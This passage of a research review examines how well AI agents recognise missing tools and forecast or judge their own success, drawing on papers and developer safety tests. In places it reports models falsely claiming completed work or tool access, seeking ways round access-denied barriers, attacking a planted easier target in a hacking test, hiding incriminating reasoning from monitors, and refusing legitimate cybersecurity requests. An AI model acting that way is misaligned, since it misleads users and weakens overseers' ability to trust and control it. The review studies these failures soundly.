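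Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on their reasoning model. Telling it not to use tools it had not been given lowered its failure rate with no tools only from 90% to 88%. They then trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In the preferred responses, the model used the tool if it was available and said so if it was missing. This training lowered the failure rate to 56%, but the model's reward on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34, even though the training had included feasible tasks to keep it from becoming passive.

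Two remedies tested on one small model are not enough to support their claim that this trade-off is unavoidable. Results from a much larger model suggest that a model can become both more capable and more likely to report what it lacks.

### Developers' tests of newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is broken. The test measures how often the model's final message fails to acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge this ten times as often as Astra.

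A second test uses coding tasks OpenAI chose because they tend to provoke false reports. The test covers claims about completed actions, access to tools, checks on the work and jobs supposedly still running in the background. Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage this behaviour, so the improvement came from the model itself.

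The ratios don't show how often Astra still fails. A tenfold difference could mean failure rates of 50% and 5%, or 1% and 0.1%. The ratios also depend on which model Astra is compared with. OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.6 reported that in coding tasks it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. If Sol was also worse than GPT-5.5 at admitting missing tools, part of Astra's gain over Sol is only a return to GPT-5.5's level.

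Another OpenAI test covers missing permissions. Each run begins just after the agent hits a barrier in its working environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. An agent that tries a workaround may know that it lacks permission, so this test measures restraint more than self-knowledge.

The same is true of a test based on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI picked the hardest problems, some of which may be impossible, and planted an easier target in the software that runs the exercise. The model was supposed to leave this target alone, even if it kept failing at the real problem. Sol attacked it 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of attempts. The score depends on whether the model cheats, so a model that reports that it cannot solve the problem scores no better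 than one that keeps trying with no chance of success.

### Refusing tasks that are possible

A model can look better on many of these tests just by refusing more. In the broken-search test, a model that always said its search tool was down would score perfectly. In HEAL, an empty plan mentions no objects, so it can't contain an invented one.

HEAL does include feasible tasks. In 876 of its 2,574 prompts, about a third, the alteration only adds an object or changes a name, so the task can still be done. Chakraborty and colleagues found that when the larger models avoided inventing objects, they planned these tasks about as well as the originals, so the altered wording had not made them give up on every task.

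Gemini 2.0 Flash invented the fewest objects in VirtualHome and refused impossible tasks most often, but this may be partly because it set fewer goals of any kind. On the original prompts in that environment, where the tasks were feasible, it produced 50% of the correct goals, the lowest share of the five larger models compared, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 68%. When all the needed objects were missing and the model had invented none, Claude refused nearly as often as Gemini (66% against 74%), but Claude invented objects more often. Neither model was clearly better at telling possible tasks from impossible ones.

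Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 but was more likely to refuse legitimate requests in coding tests related to cybersecurity. Those refusals concern what the model is willing to do, so they don't show that it underrates its abilities. Testing for that requires pairs of harmless requests that differ only in whether the needed tool is available. Such a test would identify overly cautious models, which refuse both requests, as well as models that accept both without checking which tools they have.

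### Whether models recognise the tests

A model may behave differently if it realises that it is being tested. A question about the current time, with no tools and almost no instructions, looks like a trap, and a model that notices this might be more careful than usual. But a model that treats the prompt as an exam may instead assume that the examiner left out the washing machine by mistake, and answer as if it were there.

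OpenAI built some of its tests, including the one with access barriers, after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have learned the answers. It could still have noticed that the situation was artificial. OpenAI looks for this by checking whether a model mentions, in its written reasoning, how it will be graded or monitored. The check can miss cases, and OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

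More realistic tasks are probably harder for agents to recognise as tests. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But nobody removed a tool from these tasks in advance, so there is no known right answer to compare with the agent's report. The flags also cover many other kinds of misbehaviour, such as using privileged access without clear approval. The smaller improvement is therefore not evidence that the broken-search test exaggerated Astra's honesty.

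### Limits of form are mostly untested

Nearly all of this evidence is about limits of the agent's setup. Yin and colleagues removed tools, Chakraborty and colleagues removed objects, and OpenAI disabled a search tool and denied access. The hardest hacking problems test limits of skill. None of these experiments gives a software agent a task that requires a body, such as signing a lease in person or delivering a parcel, and HEAL assumes that the agent has a robot body. Astra's improvement with the broken search tool is therefore little reason to expect that it would decline an invitation to meet someone in person.

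The same matched pairs could also test whether an agent distinguishes doing a task itself from having someone else do it. An agent without a body cannot carry out "Bring the parcel to my desk", but it can carry out "Have someone bring the parcel to my desk" if it can message a person who does deliveries. If the agent refuses both requests, it has learned to avoid requests about parcels. Accepting both means it has not distinguished its own abilities from those of the people it works with.

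The request would also have to come at a realistic point in the agent's work. Yin and colleagues' questions and HEAL's tasks each require a single response, but the shopkeeper in Project Vend made its promise while running a business, the day after a long and confused exchange.

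## Agents' forecasts of their own success

An agent may fail at a task even when it has every tool it needs. Researchers can ask it for the chance that it will succeed before it attempts the task (in-advance confidence) or for the chance that its work is correct after it finishes (after-the-fact confidence). When an agent is about to promise to do a task, only in-advance confidence is available.

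### Before the work starts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers showed each model a task, told it not to solve it and asked for the percentage chance that a single attempt would succeed. They also warned it that failing after a confident prediction would have very serious consequences. Each model then attempted the tasks in a separate step.

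Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most still ranked the tasks better than chance, giving higher probabilities to the ones they went on to solve. Each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the one before. Their AUROCs, which measure how well they ranked the tasks, seemed to rise too, though most Claude models still ranked tasks worse than several Llama and GPT models did. The Llama and GPT models showed no clear improvement in forecasting as their general ability rose.

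The team switched off hidden reasoning for this test because a model that reasons can solve a short task first and then report on a solution it already has. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model would forecast better if it could think the task over first.

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues tested forecasts by agents that could inspect the code before a repair began. Each forecaster was a separate agent running on the same model as the one making the repair. It could search the code and read its history, but could not change or run anything. The 100 repairs were a random sample from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose repairs change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex forecast a success rate of about 70% and achieved 35%, Claude Opus 4.5 forecast 64% and achieved 27%, and Gemini 3 Pro forecast 99% and achieved 22%. Nearly all of Gemini's forecasts were at the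 top of the scale, so they could do little to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

Neither team gave its tasks to people, so the results don't show whether a human programmer would forecast better. Barkan and colleagues cite an experiment by Cash and colleagues in which people and models judged their own answers to trivia questions and their own readings of hand-drawn pictures. The models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as the people did, or better.

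### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested how models' forecasts affect their decisions by offering them nine contracts in sequence, each for one Python task. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and received the result. All of this stayed in its context, and the prompt included an instruction to treat failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

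The team built the contracts from 271 tasks that all the tested models could solve and 193 that none of them could. There are 512 ways to arrange nine contracts of these two kinds, and the team ran each arrangement once. Half of the contracts were therefore impossible for the model. Accepting everything would earn nothing on average, as would declining everything, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so the team swapped some of their tasks to keep the odds even.)

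This design leaves out every task that some models solve and others fail. A model could therefore get a perfect score by predicting which tasks are hard for language models in general, without any information about its own particular abilities.

Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about 50%, the rate of a perfect forecaster, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and continued to earn almost nothing. More capable models usually learned more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

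The successful models had hardly improved at telling which tasks they could do. Their profits rose mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. When half the contracts are impossible, the expected profit in dollars per contract offered is half the difference between the share of possible contracts a model accepts and the share of impossible ones it accepts. A model that accepts 98% of the possible contracts and 92% of the impossible ones therefore earns an average of 3 cents per contract offered. If it becomes more selective and accepts 65% and 35%, it earns 15 cents, even though it ranks the tasks as before.

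All the models kept forecasting success rates above 50%, although they could not do half of the tasks. Sonnet 3.5's forecasts fell much less than its acceptance rate. To explain this, Barkan and colleagues looked at how the models turned forecasts into decisions. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had won or lost so far, then looked for a cut-off forecast in each group, above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs reproduced nearly all of the decisions.

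A cut-off also implies something about how the model values money. A rational agent whose chance of success is exactly at the cut-off p is indifferent between accepting and declining. If it has w dollars, and u is the utility (the value to the agent) of having a given amount, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose a model that has broken even so far has a cut-off of 0.7. If u(0) is 0 and u(1) is 1, then u(−1) is −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar counts more than twice as much as winning one. Every model was risk-averse in this way, whatever its winnings, which is why a modest drop in confidence could lead to many refusals. When the cut-off is well above 0.5, a forecast can fall below it and still overstate the model's chance of success.

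The team concluded that the models chose roughly rationally given their forecasts, and made poor decisions because those forecasts were inflated. If so, better forecasts would improve their decisions without any training in how to choose.

Part of the evidence that the models are rational is weaker than it looks. The team found that utility always rose with money, as it should for a rational agent, but their equation guarantees this for any cut-off p between 0 and 1, because it makes each extra dollar worth (1 − p)/p times the one before, and that ratio is always positive. The relevant evidence is how consistently the models kept to a cut-off, though even this is easy for a model that accepts nearly everything.

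Similarly, a model may not rely on its stated probabilities when it decides. Barkan and colleagues point out that the probabilities predicted the decisions very well. But the prompt had models write both on one line, with the probability first, so a model could have made its decision fit the number it had just written. The experiment doesn't show that an agent uses such an estimate when nobody asks for one.

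### Whether confidence rises or falls during the work

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used longer tasks: 499 software issues from SWE-bench Verified. They gave each model up to 70 tool calls per issue and asked it after every call how likely it was to resolve the issue. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, this time with reasoning switched on for four of the ten.

Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, although the team had expected forecasts to improve as a model got to know a task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident. In the early steps, the Sonnet models got better at separating successes from failures, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve. But it also rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, and in the later steps their AUROC fell below its starting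 value. Most of the OpenAI models got better at ranking tasks as they worked. The models that reasoned were no better at forecasting than the others, and some were worse, so switching reasoning off probably didn't cause the overconfidence in the first two experiments.

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence moved in the opposite direction. At three points during each repair, they had an agent running the same model read the record of the work so far and estimate the chance of success. The table gives the average estimate at each point.

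| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's repairs and 71% of GPT's. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet" and consider it uninformative, because average confidence stayed within five points between repairs that would succeed and those that would fail. Claude's estimates even fell slightly further on successful repairs than on failed ones (46 points against 38). Gemini may be an exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, but that figure depends on only 22 successes.

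The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. In the earlier one, the model doing the work also gave the estimates. In the later one, a separate agent read the record and was told to look for signs of confusion, which may have lowered its estimates. The averages also cover different things, because when a model finished early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to the remaining steps. Their later averages therefore include more and more finished work, and estimates seem to be higher for finished work. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate rose from 17% near the end of a repair to 61% once there was a complete patch to look at. The studies also used different models and tasks, and neither team varied these factors one at a time.

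Agents can also become less confident when they rate themselves, without a separate reader. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step while working on research questions that can take dozens of web searches. Average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, while the success rate was 31%.

Here, though, the agents' confidence was informative by the end of a run. Its average AUROC for separating success from failure was at best 0.60 halfway through but reached 0.85 at the final step. Li and colleagues attribute the change to agents abandoning one line of search for another, which happened 8.5 times per run on the questions whose answers were hardest to find. Confidence reported halfway through may therefore concern an idea the agent is about to drop. The researchers tried three ways of asking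 for the agent's confidence on one of the models, including a separate call after each step, and all three produced the same late rise in AUROC.

Agents changed direction less often on command-line tasks, where their earlier changes stay in place and limit what they can do next. For three models that Li and colleagues tested on such tasks, AUROCs were 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. How soon confidence becomes useful therefore seems to depend partly on the kind of task.

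An AUROC calculated across many tasks can also make an agent seem better at detecting its own failures than it is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two repairs that an agent attempted ten times each, succeeding nine times on the first and once on the second. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first repair a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second a 10% chance gets an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 attempts. But it uses no information about individual attempts, so it can't distinguish the one failure on the first repair from the nine successes.

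In the October 2026 study, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind the usual AUROC were between different tasks or different agents. When the team compared only attempts by the same agent at the same task, early warning signals scored between 0.50 and 0.55, close to guessing. They calculated that abandoning a run early would save resources only if this figure reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), a study of training, reports a similar gap in untrained agents doing simulated household tasks, with early AUROCs of about 0.83 between tasks and at most 0.61 within them.

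An agent needs to know which tasks are hard when it decides whether to accept one, so the AUROCs for forecasts made in advance are relevant to that decision. They are much weaker evidence about whether an agent can tell, partway through a task, that it should stop and warn the person waiting for the result.

### Judging finished work

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, estimates made after a repair was finished were still unreliable, although far more information was available than at the start. A reviewing agent on the same model saw the task, the proposed patch and the repaired code, then estimated the chance that the repair had succeeded. Its estimates averaged 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, two to three and a half times the actual success rates. Large overestimates were more common than large underestimates. Across all the study's methods, 62%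 of the estimates for failed repairs were at least 70%, while 11% of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30%.

The reviews seemed slightly worse at ranking repairs than the forecasts that agents made before any work began. The table gives the AUROCs, with 95% intervals in brackets where the study reports them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
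| After the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After the work, when told to look for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

One task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, shows how a patch might mislead a reviewer. The agent that forecast beforehand estimated a 45% chance of success, because the task required knowing the exact name of an option in another program. The reviewer saw a plausible name in the patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

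The intervals are too wide to establish that seeing the finished work makes the models' judgments worse. All three models did better before seeing it, but that would happen by chance one time in eight. Barkan and colleagues had about five times as many tasks, and found that four of their ten models ranked the tasks significantly better after finishing than after the first tool call. The other six showed no significant gain. Seeing the finished work therefore helps some models, though less reliably than one might expect.

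The sample of 100 tasks is small but large enough to show overconfidence. Gemini succeeded on 22 of them, so its true success rate is probably between 15% and 31%, far below 77%.

Kaddour and colleagues then changed the reviewer's instructions from judging whether the patch was correct to searching for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving an estimate. This reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points in every model. One patch added a missing book identifier to the list of fields that a library website fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the result and gave it 25%. The patch failed. The extra scrutiny more than doubled the average cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

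Lower estimates on average can improve calibration even if the reviewer has learned nothing about any particular patch. To check for this, the team compared how far estimates fell on successful and failed repairs. If the search finds real bugs, estimates should fall further on the failures.

For GPT-5.2-Codex they fell by nearly the same amount, 11 and 12 points, so the prompt had simply lowered the reviewer's estimates overall. The team got much better calibration by applying Platt scaling to the ordinary reviews, which fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into realistic ones. This cut the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates would probably all be fairly close to 35%, so the reviewer, like Agent C in the earlier example, would be of little use for choosing between tasks.

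Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed repairs and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. We would expect larger drops on failed repairs if the reviewers had found real faults. Both models' AUROCs also rose, but neither increase was statistically significant, so the evidence only suggests that searching for bugs helps the models distinguish successful repairs from failed ones.

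Prompting the three models to search for bugs made them disagree more. Before starting work, they made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. After searching for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right about 38% of those. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that they can do a task, since they tend to be overconfident about the same tasks.

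Taking the lower of GPT's estimates from before and after the work reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher one gave GPT the best AUROC of any method, 0.68, but made its overconfidence worse. A developer who wants to choose between tasks might therefore prefer the higher estimate, while one who wants a realistic probability might prefer the lower.

The reviewers in this study were fresh copies that had not written the patches, so the results may not show how an agent judges its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, March 2026) tested this difference by having models write patches and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. When a model rated a patch in a new conversation, with the patch included in the user's message, its ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated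 the patch later in the same conversation in which it wrote it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. The ratings rose mostly for broken patches.

Models judged a patch more leniently when it appeared in their own earlier output, but merely telling them that they had written it made little difference. This suggests that an agent reviewing its work before ending a session would be more lenient than Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers, who were already much too confident. The size of the effect may not carry over, because fresh reviewers performed so differently in the two studies. Those in Khullar and colleagues' study reached an AUROC of 0.99, far above the 0.51 to 0.58 in the table, perhaps because the models were given the relevant files and wrote each patch in a single step.

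In a small check with 25 patches, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT's and Gemini's estimates were both higher for GPT's patches. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own. GPT solved more of the tasks, which may justify some of the difference, so GPT's higher estimates for its own patches are not clear evidence of favouritism. The estimates were too high for both models' patches.

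### Models released since

The models in both studies are now a year or more old, and results for newer models are less uniform. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) repeated the in-advance test in October 2026 on two sets of command-line tasks, running every model 32 times on each task to get a good estimate of its true success rate. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, was overconfident by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small models that can run on a personal computer, were overconfident by 22 to 41 points.

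GLM-5.2's lower overconfidence partly reflects better performance rather than better self-knowledge. It solved 73% of the easier tasks, so its average forecast could exceed its success rate by at most 27 points. The three models' average forecasts on those tasks were fairly close, at about 86% for GLM-5.2, 77% for Tmax-9B and 80% for Qwen3.5-9B, while their success rates ranged from 42% to 73%. If a model keeps forecasting about 85% while its skill improves, its overconfidence will shrink even if it gets no better at judging its own abilities. On one task in the harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

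In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) report a model that usually underrated its work. In preliminary experiments published in October 2026, agents had to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its manual, then score their result out of 100. The researchers compared this score with the official one from hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, sometimes giving it more than 90 when the official score was below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually scored its work too low, typically by more than 10 points.

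Opus 5 is the clearest exception to the general overconfidence, but it also did very well at the task, with an accuracy of 96.8% against Sol's 82.0%. An agent that accurate has little room to overrate itself, and if it habitually answers "86", it will seem to underrate itself. Opus 5 gave itself 86 on two runs that earned 99.5 and 96.7. When it did badly, it overrated itself. On an attempt to rebuild the programming language PHP, both Opus 5 and Sol guessed about 70, and the real scores were 7 and 14.5. The agents were estimating the quality of their finished work, which is not the same as the probability of success.

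In the same experiments, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 how long each program would take, and both said around an hour and a half for most of them. That was about right for Opus 4.8, which took 85 minutes on average, but GPT-5.5 averaged only 17.5 minutes. GPT-5.5 was too pessimistic about time, while the agents were too optimistic about quality, so a general tendency to optimism can't explain both errors. Estimates that vary too little with the task and the model would explain more of the pattern.

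The hardest test so far of agents' confidence in advance used unsolved mathematical problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved spaces using calculus. They told the model to choose conjectures it had at least a 50% chance of settling and to state a probability for each. It then worked on them for almost three weeks, with tools for searching the literature and running calculations. The researchers removed 13 entries that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54 of the remaining 87. It settled nine, with computer-checked proofs, which is still a remarkable result for mathematics.

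The model's average forecast was 61.7% and its success rate was 10.3%, a gap of 51 points. It was a reasoning model with plenty of time, so neither a ban on thinking nor a small budget explains the gap. The model's choice of problems may explain part of it. A forecaster whose errors cancel out over all problems will still look overconfident on the ones it rates most highly, because it has overrated many of them. The researchers also found that the model often mistook a promising first step for a complete proof. It gave its highest forecast, 90%, to a problem that it reduced to a set of inequalities but could not finish.

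The model's forecasts were better at ranking the problems than at estimating its chance of solving each one. The AUROC was 0.71, but the uncertainty is large because the model solved only nine problems (a rough 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 0.9), and it solved several of them with the same argument. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited computing time would do well to start with those 17.

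An agent that used these forecasts to decide which problems to accept would still have lost money. Under Barkan and colleagues' stakes, an agent gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, so the threshold for accepting a problem is a 50% chance of success. Sol Ultra would have accepted all 87 problems and lost $69. If it had accepted only the 17 it was most confident of solving, it would have lost $9.

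## Tests of choices rather than statements

Most of the forecasts described so far were statements that researchers asked models to make. A model can produce such a statement without consulting anything about itself, by repeating a pattern from its training text, in which people often sound sure about capital cities and unsure about obscure dates. Ackerman (2025) therefore studied models' choices, as psychologists do with animals, in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, a paper presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026.

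Because monkeys can't say how confident they are, psychologists give them memory or perception tests of varying difficulty and let them skip any of them. If a monkey mostly skips the tests it would have failed, it must have some information about its chances. But that information may not be about its own memory, because the monkey could have learned that it does badly on blurry pictures and skip those. Language models have learned far more cues like this than a monkey has, so a test of their choices has to control for them.

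### Answering or delegating

Ackerman's version of the skipping test is the Delegate Game. The model first answers every question in a baseline test to establish what it gets right. It then sees 50 practice questions and how often an invented teammate answered them correctly. For each new question, it must either answer or pass the question to the teammate. The goal is the highest team total, so the model gains nothing by sounding confident or modest.

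Seventeen models played, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. There were 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 questions about obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer form. Ackerman recorded surface cues to a question's difficulty, such as its topic, its length, the type of answer and how hard people had rated it. Where possible, the model also estimated what share of college-educated people would know the answer. The main measure was the partial correlation between a model's choices and its baseline results, which is the correlation left after accounting for these cues.

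Many models scored above zero, though few did so on all four question sets. Newer models generally did better, but the highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in choices that the surface cues left unexplained. Baseline results are a crude measure of confidence because a model can be confident and wrong, so Ackerman also measured how evenly some models spread probability across the answer options. The partial correlation with this measure of uncertainty reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

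"Limited" in the title means that the signal is real but weak, that it appears on only some kinds of question, and that models use it poorly. A team can beat its better member only if the model hands over the right questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team did so, by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer facts.

Some models hardly delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record, and OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering the questions themselves. Others followed misleading cues. Several, for example, delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Nearly 30% of the cues that predicted delegation were misleading in this way.

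The game also illustrated why models' explanations are poor evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 had not been told how it scored on its own practice answers, but it claimed to have got 22% of them right when it delegated one question and 64% when it answered another. Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were. Their stated confidence depended more on surface cues than their choices did and, in most cases, less on their own uncertainty in the baseline test. Choices are therefore better evidence than statements here, although the cues influenced both.

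A second game tested whether models can predict their own answers. Ackerman told each model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To do this reliably, the model must work out what it would have answered and avoid it. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in this game with how often they did so when told only that the earlier response had been lost. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that could not be explained by random guessing, picking implausible options or general confusion. These were not the models that did best at delegating, so estimating whether one knows an answer and predicting what that answer will be seem to be separate skills.

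### Planning under a budget

An agent with a queue of jobs also has to decide how much effort to spend on each. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Dipta, May 2026) tested this by giving models 30 problems at a time and a budget of tokens, the word fragments in which models write. The model had to commit to a plan listing which problems it would attempt, in what order and with how many tokens each, and could not revise it after seeing how the first problems went. Each attempt used up tokens that another problem might need, whereas Barkan and colleagues' models could judge each contract separately.

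Al Nazi and Dipta first ran each model once on every problem, recording whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. In the main test, the budget was half of what the model had used on the whole set. Every problem was worth one point, so the points gave no hint about difficulty. The score compares the model's plan with two others:

score = (points from the model's plan − points from a random plan) / (points from the best plan − points from a random plan)

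The best plan comes from a planner that knows in advance which problems the model will solve and what resources each will take. Suppose this plan earns 12 points and random plans average 7. A model whose plan earns 9 points scores 0.4, because it gains 2 of the 5 points that separate the best plan from the random average. A model whose plan earns 5 points scores −0.4.

The plans were carried out in two ways. In the advisory version, each attempt ran to its natural end and only the total budget counted. In the binding version, an attempt stopped when it reached the model's own allocation and earned nothing if unfinished. The table shows four of the 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting on programming-contest problems.

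| | Problems solved in the first run | Score, advisory | Score, binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1, no reasoning | 18% | 0.88 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 34% | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Mini, reasoning | 41% | −0.44 | −0.64 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning | 49% | −0.80 | −0.93 |

Among these models, the one that solved the most problems made the worst plan, and the one that solved the fewest made the best. This selection is extreme, but across the whole study, models that were better at solving problems were not consistently better at planning. Turning reasoning on usually helped models solve more problems, but in about half of the comparisons it left their advisory plans no better or made them worse. Planning skill also varied by subject. For instance, GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.19 on competition mathematics.

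The scores for one of the four subjects, Humanity's Last Exam, are difficult to interpret. This exam consists of very hard expert questions, which models were given in sets of 30. Under a convention in the paper's appendix, any plan counts as perfect if the model could not solve any of the problems in the set. Models solved only 1% to 8% of the exam's questions, so many sets probably contained none they could solve.

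Most models scored below zero once their allocations became binding, which shows that they badly underestimated how many tokens they would need. They did not necessarily choose problems worse than chance, because the random plans they were compared with had no limit on individual problems. In a follow-up, Al Nazi and Dipta told three models the allocations they had set themselves but did not cut them off for exceeding them. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within its allocation on 37% of problems, GLM 5.1 on 16% and Kimi K2.5 on 6%.

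Al Nazi and Dipta also tried problems with no solution. When every problem in the set was unsolvable, the right plan was to include none of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash left out about three quarters of the problems and Qwen 2.5 32B left out 40%, but Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B left out less than 8%. Al Nazi and Dipta attribute the difference between the two Qwen models to reasoning training. But the two are from different generations, so other changes could explain it, and Gemini, which left out the most of the four, is also a reasoning model. A model that leaves out most problems of every kind would also do well on this test.

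Unlike the Delegate Game, TRIAGE has no control for surface cues. It therefore can't separate self-knowledge from a general sense of which problems are hard, and the contract experiment has the same limitation. Al Nazi and Dipta accept that a model's self-assessment in TRIAGE is closer to an assessment of its class of models, because the model has no memory of its past performance.

### Judging that a tool is needed and calling it

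When a model makes a bad choice, neither of these experiments can fully show whether it didn't know it would fail or knew and attempted the problem anyway. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a test called KAPRO that measures knowledge and action separately. In the "knowing" part, a model sees a task and a list of tools and marks each tool as essential or not, without doing the task. In the "acting" part, it gets the same task with the tools available, and the researchers record which ones it calls.

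Some of the 1,076 tasks need tools throughout, such as those that depend on live data. Others, such as translation and summarisation, should need none, and the rest combine the two. Each part of the test has its own accuracy score, based on the overlap between the tools a model picks and the tools the task needs. If a task needs a weather tool and the model picks that and a calculator, the overlap is one tool out of two, or 0.5. Picking any tool for a task that needs none scores zero.

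Combining the two parts gives four possible outcomes. The table shows how often each occurred for three of the 18 models on the tasks that should need no tool.

| Judgement | Action | Name | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Consistent competence | 55% | 3% | 6% |
| Right | Wrong | Alignment issue | 39% | 42% | 2% |
| Wrong | Right | Behavioural competence | 3% | 8% | 39% |
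| Wrong | Wrong | Cognitive issue | 3% | 47% | 53% |

Claude correctly judged that it needed no tool on about 45% of these tasks, then called one on nearly all of them. Qwen mostly did the reverse, marking tools as essential and then often finishing the task without them.

Li and colleagues score each model by the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is low if either is low. The average over the 18 models was 92 out of 100 on tasks that needed tools throughout, 52 on mixed tasks and 31 on tasks that should have needed none. Models seem to treat the presence of a tool as a reason to use it. Reasoning helped on the tasks that needed tools. Qwen3-235B, for example, judged correctly but acted wrongly on these 44% of the time without reasoning and 4% with it. On the tasks that needed none, reasoning improved many models' judgement but did not stop the unnecessary calls.

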